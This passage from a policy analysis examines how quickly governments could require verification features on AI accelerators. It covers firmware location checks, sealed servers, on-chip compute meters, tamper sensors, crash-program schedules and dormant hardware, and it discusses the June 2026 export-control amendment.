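On the other hand, even an emergency security review of new firmware takes about three months, so a single deadline doesn't suit every method. Company statements and the first inspections could begin within 180 days, while pings might reasonably take up to a year. In Congress, almost 19 months passed between the bill's introduction and Scott's endorsement, more than three times the original 180-day deadline.

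Shorter deadlines would also require a plan for handling mistakes. The May 2025 bill would have made exporters report promptly when they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. The June amendment allows a broader rule requiring exporters to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries. This would catch more smuggling but also produce reports about broken network cards and faulty keys, so the amendment directs Commerce to allow reasonable time for repairs.

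### The second stage and the next chip designs

The first stage deals with what is already possible. In the second, Commerce would study better protection, especially against owners who tamper with chips or disable the checks. Commerce would have to assess whether each method works, what it costs, how much it slows the chip and whether it creates new weaknesses. It would also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat the method at scale, which would help show whether pings need stronger hardware to support them.

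The second stage has become weaker since 2025. The first version would have obliged Commerce to require any further mechanisms it judged appropriate, whereas the June 2026 amendment only permits it to do so. The first version also required Commerce to study workload verification, meaning ways to check what a chip has computed. The June amendment doesn't mention workload verification, although it allows for "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. This process is therefore less likely to produce a meter for checking limits on AI training than it was in May 2025.

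The deadlines also leave too little time for a normal chip design cycle. If the bill were enacted on January 1, 2027, Commerce could finish its assessment on January 1, 2029 and require further mechanisms by January 1, 2031. That gives chipmakers two years, but they normally take about two and a quarter to two and a half years to get from architecture freeze to shipment. An accelerator shipping on the deadline would have had its architecture frozen between July and October 2028, before the assessment was complete.

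Nvidia's two-year cycle for new architectures makes the problem worse. The design of the architecture due in 2030 would probably freeze in early 2028, and the design of the next one in early 2030. New circuits that Commerce identified in January 2029 would miss the 2028 freeze and ship in 2032, at least a year after the latest date for the requirement. A new tamper sensor that needed more than about a year of development would also miss the 2030 freeze and could take until 2034.

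The original schedule would have worked better for hardware. It gave Commerce one year for the assessment, until January 1, 2028, just before Nvidia will probably freeze its 2030 architecture. The chips might have shipped a few months after the January 2030 deadline, but they would have come two years earlier than under the June 2026 schedule. One extra year for a government study can delay the chips by two years. This is the strongest support for Rehman's complaint about long deadlines, although it depends on rough guesses about Nvidia's plans.

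The July 2025 draft, an intermediate version, seems to have moved the assessment from one year to two but left the report on its results due after one, presumably by mistake. The June amendment makes both due after two years, then requires them annually for three more years. If each assessment starts its own two-year period, Commerce could impose a requirement as late as January 2034.

Chipmakers could strengthen the firmware, and operators could add tamper-evident housings, within two years of the assessment, without waiting for a new architecture. Commerce could also help speed up hardware changes. The June amendment requires its first report, due by July 30, 2027, to identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust. If Commerce named a specific hardware feature in that report, chip architects would have roughly six months to reserve space for it before the early 2028 freeze.

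## How far a crash program could shorten the schedule

In an emergency, a government could try to shorten the normal chip design cycle with a crash program that had ample money and the chipmakers' full cooperation. Such a program could probably put location checks on the first 10,000 accelerators in about five months instead of nine. It might get a secure meter into new chips in about 17 months instead of 41, but only if the chipmaker agreed to modify a chip it had already designed.

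### What the program needs

These figures rest on five assumptions:

1. The government has legal authority to require the feature and to compensate companies that lose sales because of it.
2. Money doesn't limit the number of teams, test machines or prototypes.
3. The accelerator's designer opens its files and assigns some of its best engineers.
4. The chip factory and the packaging plant put the program's wafers first.
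5. Everyone agrees on the first day what the feature must do.

Money is the easiest thing for a crash program to supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a three-year public program, costing about $30 million, that would build a mature prototype of a guarantee processor and its enclosure and then hand the work to industry. Ten programs of that size would cost less than 2 percent of Nvidia's monthly revenue from server parts.

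Extra teams mostly improve the chance of success. If each enclosure design has a 50 percent chance of surviving attack tests, the chance that at least one of three independent designs survives is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. Petrie and Aarne suggest exploring alternative designs in parallel if there are enough researchers. They would start each project small and expand the ones that need more attention.

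A crash program would have trouble getting priority at chip factories. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first at American companies, but most advanced accelerators are made and packaged in Taiwan. The program would need TSMC's agreement, and probably the Taiwanese government's.

The assumption about the specification is the most optimistic. US officials could write a specification for location checks on exported chips in weeks if they had to. A treaty would require the United States and China to agree on what to count, who reads the results and whose engineers inspect the design, and more money would hardly speed up those talks.

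### Where a crash program saves time

The table shows how a crash program might change the schedule, in months, for a self-contained meter. The normal figures come from the stages described earlier, and the crash figures are rough estimates.

| Stage | Normal | Crash program | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next architecture freeze | 12 months on average | None | Engineers modify an existing chip |
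| Design, verification and layout | 16–17 months | 9 months | Most of the chip stays the same |
| Masks and wafer processing | 4–5 months | 3 months | Priority wafers |
| Wafer test and packaging | 1–2 months | 1 month | Reserved machines |
| Testing, qualification and server integration | 6 months | 4 months | More laboratories and more accepted risk |
| Total | About 41 months | 17 months | |

Half of the 24 months saved come from the first row. In a normal program, chipmakers wait for a new architecture to add a meter because they don't want to reopen a finished design. A crash program would instead add the meter to a second version of a chip whose circuits already work, such as Rubin. Many of the original test results would remain valid if the meter read signals without changing them.

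Engineers could save more time by giving up some performance. They could run the whole chip a few percent slower, so that signals on longer wires still arrive before the next clock tick. They could also remove one arithmetic cluster to make room for the meter, though that would leave fewer spares to replace defective clusters. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies might accept a 20 percent increase in cost if the feature had high-level support, enough to make a fairly clumsy design acceptable.

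Extra engineers would be of limited help because they would first have to learn an unfamiliar chip with 80 billion transistors or more. They would be most useful in testing the chip's design, because separate teams can run separate tests on separate emulators.

The 1,000-hour stress test still takes six weeks. A program could ship the first chips before the test ends and replace them if the samples fail, which is a reasonable risk for a meter made of ordinary circuits. Shipping early would be reckless for a new adhesive or sensing mesh, because nobody would have experience with how the material ages.

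### Priority wafers

A factory can mark a batch of wafers, usually 25, as a "hot lot", which goes to the front of the line at every machine. Factories rarely publish hot-lot times, so the crash estimate uses the pace of the best factories, about 80 days for a chip with 100 layers, and adds two weeks for masks. Rapidus promises to finish urgent orders in 15 days, which would save two more months if it can deliver.

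Priority shortens the wait for only a few lots at a time, because if every lot were urgent, the queues would be as long as before. The program needs very few priority lots. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest dies, so a lot of 25 wafers has about 1,500. If all of them worked, that would be enough for 750 accelerators with two dies each, which is plenty for testing. The first 10,000 accelerators might need another 500 wafers, but these could go through at normal speed because they only have to be ready when the tests on the priority lot end.

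Packaging those 10,000 accelerators would take roughly 800 CoWoS wafers. If TSMC reaches the rumored 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that would be less than half a percent of one month's output. Giving the first batch priority at the factory would therefore displace few other chips, but trying to replace every accelerator in service would displace a very large number of them.

### Two fast accelerator projects

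Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator for running trained models, is the classic example of a fast project. Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months, according to a paper by its engineers quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Google opens up about its Tensor Processing Unit*. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* gives 14 months, counting from the start of design work in 2013. Unlike most claims about fast chips, both figures include manufacturing and data center deployment.

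Google moved quickly partly by keeping the job small. The chip had one task, and the team designed it to fit into the disk-drive slots of servers Google already had. The team's theme was "go fast and run with scissors." Google was also the only customer, so nobody outside the company had to approve the chip. It was also either lucky or very careful, because according to Google Cloud, it shipped the first silicon without bug fixes or mask changes. A second full pass through the factory would probably have added about half a year.

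OpenAI's Jalapeño is a better test of how fast a chip can be developed today. OpenAI (2026) said development took nine months from "initial design" to tapeout, but other accounts date the start of development earlier.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Time until tapeout in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Broadcom begin working together | April 2024 | 19 months |
| OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing | Mid-2024 | 16 months |
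| "Initial design" in OpenAI's announcement | February 2025 | 9 months |

McKay wrote in October 2025, in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, that the companies had been working together for 18 months, which gives the April date. The mid-2024 date and the 16 months come from *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), and Peddie gives the same figures in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*. In early 2025, about when the nine months began, TechSpot was already reporting that a team of 40 expected to send a design to TSMC within months. OpenAI may have restarted the design around then or left the preliminary work out of its nine-month count. The 16-month figure is more useful for planning a new program, because a government would also have to assemble a team and choose an architecture.

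After tapeout, the project ran at ordinary speed. When Shan and colleagues published in late August 2026, OpenAI had been testing real chips for three months, so the chips must have arrived about six months after tapeout, which is the normal time for masks, wafers and packaging. A second version, with about 25 percent better performance per watt, was already in the factory. OpenAI planned its first deployment for the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expected most of the production near the end of 2027, two years after a tapeout that OpenAI believes set a speed record.

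By the same analysis, Nvidia's Rubin reached tapeout only a month before Jalapeño, yet its systems began reaching customers in mid-2026. The comparison is a little unfair because both dates are for the complete package design, and Rubin's individual dies may have gone to the factory earlier. But Nvidia also had its suppliers, racks and customers ready. A crash program would need such preparation at least as much as it would need fast designers.

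Neither project faced the hardest parts of adding a meter to a flagship chip. Google and OpenAI chose their own specifications and could drop whatever threatened the schedule, whereas a meter has to work with every feature that the flagship's customers already use. Jalapeño's designers also had no reason to treat its owner as an attacker. Delaying a flagship also costs far more, since a three-month delay would put up to $48 billion of Nvidia's sales at risk. A separate version of an existing chip avoids most of that risk but takes engineers away from the next generation.

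### What AI-assisted design changes

AI now does expert-level work on individual parts of a chip. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance shrank Jalapeño's matrix engine by 10 percent and another type of arithmetic unit by 8 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had also improved circuits for AMD and had designed a processor core from a written specification, using the open standard RISC-V. A guarantee processor would need roughly that kind of core.

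AI also helped after the chips came back from the factory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes getting three unplanned models to run well on the chip within two months. For some parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

These results measure area and speed of computation, and it is less clear how many months AI removes from a whole project. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half. But Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months or more, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tapeout. OpenAI's 16 months is 11 percent less than 18 months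 and 56 percent less than three years. Nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison, and OpenAI also had a lot of money and Broadcom's experience.

For a crash program, the more important limit is how much of the schedule AI can affect. In the estimate above, nine of the 17 months come before tapeout and eight after it. If AI makes the design work *s* times faster, the total in months is

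*T* = 9 ÷ *s* + 8

Doubling the speed of writing and checking RTL would shorten the schedule to 12.5 months, and a tenfold increase would shorten it to just under nine. A large speedup is quite plausible given how capable AI models had become by late 2026, but it would still leave eight months of manufacturing and testing. AI could shorten that a little by finding faults faster and by getting the design right the first time, which would avoid the months a respin would add.

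### An estimate for all four routes

The times in the table are original calculations, and no published source gives comparable figures for all four routes. Each time runs from an agreed specification until the first 10,000 accelerators have a working feature. For firmware, the setback is a withdrawn release; for the retrofit, it is a redesigned module; for the meter, a full respin; and for the sensor, a failed qualification round.

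| Route and example | Normal | Normal with a setback | Crash | Crash with a setback | Crash date if work starts January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware: signed location replies | 9 months | 12 months | 5 months | 7 months | June 2027 |
| Retrofit: sealed server with a new management module | 30 months | 36 months | 14 months | 18 months | March 2028 |
| New logic: self-contained meter | 41 months | 51 months | 17 months | 23 months | June 2028 |
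| New packaging: sensing mesh around the chip | 65 months | 75 months | 26 months | 32 months | March 2029 |

A firmware update takes five months in a crash program. Engineers spend one month writing the code. The minimum emergency review and corrections take three more, while server makers test the update with their own firmware. Signing and installation take the last month.

The retrofit takes 14 months: six for design and prototypes, four for attack tests and corrections, three for manufacture and one for installation. This schedule is possible only with reprogrammable chips, which Lucid uses in its prototypes, because a custom processor would need its own tapeout. Suppliers order parts while the attack tests are still running and accept that they may have to throw some away. Installation is quick because 10,000 accelerators fill only 1,250 eight-GPU servers.

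Developing the sensor for new packaging would take 14 months. Several teams would try different materials at once, and package engineers would start working with the most promising one before the other trials finished. Two rounds of package qualification would then take eight months, and building up production would take another four. This estimate assumes that the mesh fits around an existing die. If the die needed a small change to read the sensor, engineers could make it during the same period.

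The packaging estimate is by far the least certain. Faster funding can't guarantee that a suitable material exists, and, as calculated earlier, a tamper-responsive sensor needs extensive testing for false alarms. A program could avoid part of that problem by using the mesh only to record tampering, so that a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of the loss of an accelerator.

In all four cases, reaching 10,000 accelerators is only the start of deployment. Firmware could spread to most cooperative owners within months, but a meter that first ships in June 2028 would take about two and a half years to reach 90 percent coverage, even if every factory immediately switched to chips with meters.

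### If the assumptions fail

The schedule for a meter depends most on the assumptions that the chipmaker will modify an existing chip and that the specification is ready on the first day. The table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong.

| | Specification ready | Specification takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker modifies an existing chip | 17 months | 29 months |
| Meter waits for the next new architecture | 37 months | 49 months |

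If the meter has to wait for a new architecture, priority wafers and extra laboratories shorten the 41-month schedule by only about four months. The host chip's design work still has to take its usual time, so the program can only speed up the steps after tapeout. A government that wants integrated features quickly should therefore negotiate with the chipmaker about reopening a finished design before spending money on anything else.

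A year of negotiation would lengthen the faster routes proportionally even more, turning a five-month firmware project into a 17-month one. Engineers can recover some of that time by starting with provisional rules. They might write the code for signed replies while diplomats argue about who runs the servers, or build a meter that counts several types of operation separately so that negotiators can decide later how to add them up. Starting early would not help much if the dispute was about whether foreign engineers may inspect the chip's design, because the answer could change the design.

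### A staged program

The routes finish at different times, so a government could have some verification almost immediately and better verification later. But work on all of them should start at the same time. If engineers waited to confirm that the firmware works before starting on the meter, they would lose five months for no technical reason.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors with access to data centers could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. It argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. It also lists work that must begin early, including tracking existing chips, securing the supply chain for new ones and building data centers that both sides trust.

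Limits on network speed could follow soon after inspections. The same work describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to anything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users but not the updates that chips exchange during training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of updates at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, sending it would take

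140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or almost 19 minutes

Installing limits on communication between groups of chips takes only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds, but researchers are developing methods that communicate much less often, so the limits would need regular review. They also would not prevent anyone from training a model small enough to fit within one group.

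Firmware could add location checks from about the fifth month of a crash program. By then, inspectors should have a list of chips to compare with the replies to those checks. From the fourteenth month, technicians would fit sealed enclosures and management modules, starting with the largest clusters. New chips with meters would arrive from about the seventeenth month, and tamper sensors perhaps nine months later.

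Each stage should reduce the work left over from the previous stage. Once a server has a reliable seal, inspectors can visit it less often. Once new chips with meters make up most of a cluster, its owner could retire the older chips instead of retrofitting them. If a later stage fails, the earlier ones stay in place, so a government that depends on inspectors for the first year should not dismiss them just because a prototype looks promising.

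### Installing hardware before anyone needs it

A government could avoid much of the emergency by having chipmakers include verification hardware now and leave it switched off. If all new accelerators had a dormant meter from mid-2028, about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power would come from chips with one by mid-2031, assuming normal growth rates. If governments then agreed on a limit, they could activate the meters with a firmware update in around five months. Without dormant meters, a crash program started in mid-2031 would ship its first chips at the end of 2032 and reach 90 percent coverage around mid-2035.

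The hardware would be cheap, since even the larger off-switch design takes up only half a percent of an H100, but chipmakers have little reason to add circuits that no customer has ordered. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise them future access to export markets if they build a specified set of security features. This would cost the government no money directly, and Nvidia's lost H20 sales show how much it might value such a promise. However, the promise would limit the government's freedom to restrict exports if the security situation changed.

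One serious objection to dormant hardware is that buyers may see it as a backdoor that somebody else can open. Requiring several governments to approve activation would reassure them somewhat, and so would publishing the circuits. Petrie and Aarne also discuss permanently limiting what future updates can do, for example by setting a minimum level of performance that no government can revoke. But if the permanent part has a security flaw, nobody can repair it without the owners' cooperation.

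An owner who objects to a feature, such as a meter, can also refuse the update that activates it. Petrie and Aarne propose making each chip require a periodic license that names the oldest firmware it may run, so that the chip stops working if its owner ignores an update for too long. But such a chip depends on a regulator, and has a working off-switch, from the day it is sold. Governments would have to choose between hardware that buyers are more likely to accept and hardware that governments can activate against the owner's wishes. Chips without the license requirement may be enough for a treaty, because a country that refused to activate its meters would at least be refusing openly.

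Dormant circuits could also turn out to measure the wrong thing or be faulty. Engineers can't know in 2026 exactly what a rule in 2031 will require chips to count, and faults are easy to miss in a block that nobody uses. Chipmakers could reduce both problems by keeping the hardware general, putting the counting rules in firmware, and letting volunteers switch the meter on early. A cloud company might volunteer if it wants to prove something to its customers.

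Probably the strongest technical objection is that attackers would also get years to study the hardware before anyone relied on it. A laboratory might test a new meter for six months, while a hostile government would have three years. But defenders would have the same three years, which would be more useful to them than the few months available in a crash program. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of current AI chips. A flaw found that way in 2028 could be fixed in the chips that ship in 2030, whereas a flaw in a meter designed in nine months might not be found until after a treaty depended on it.
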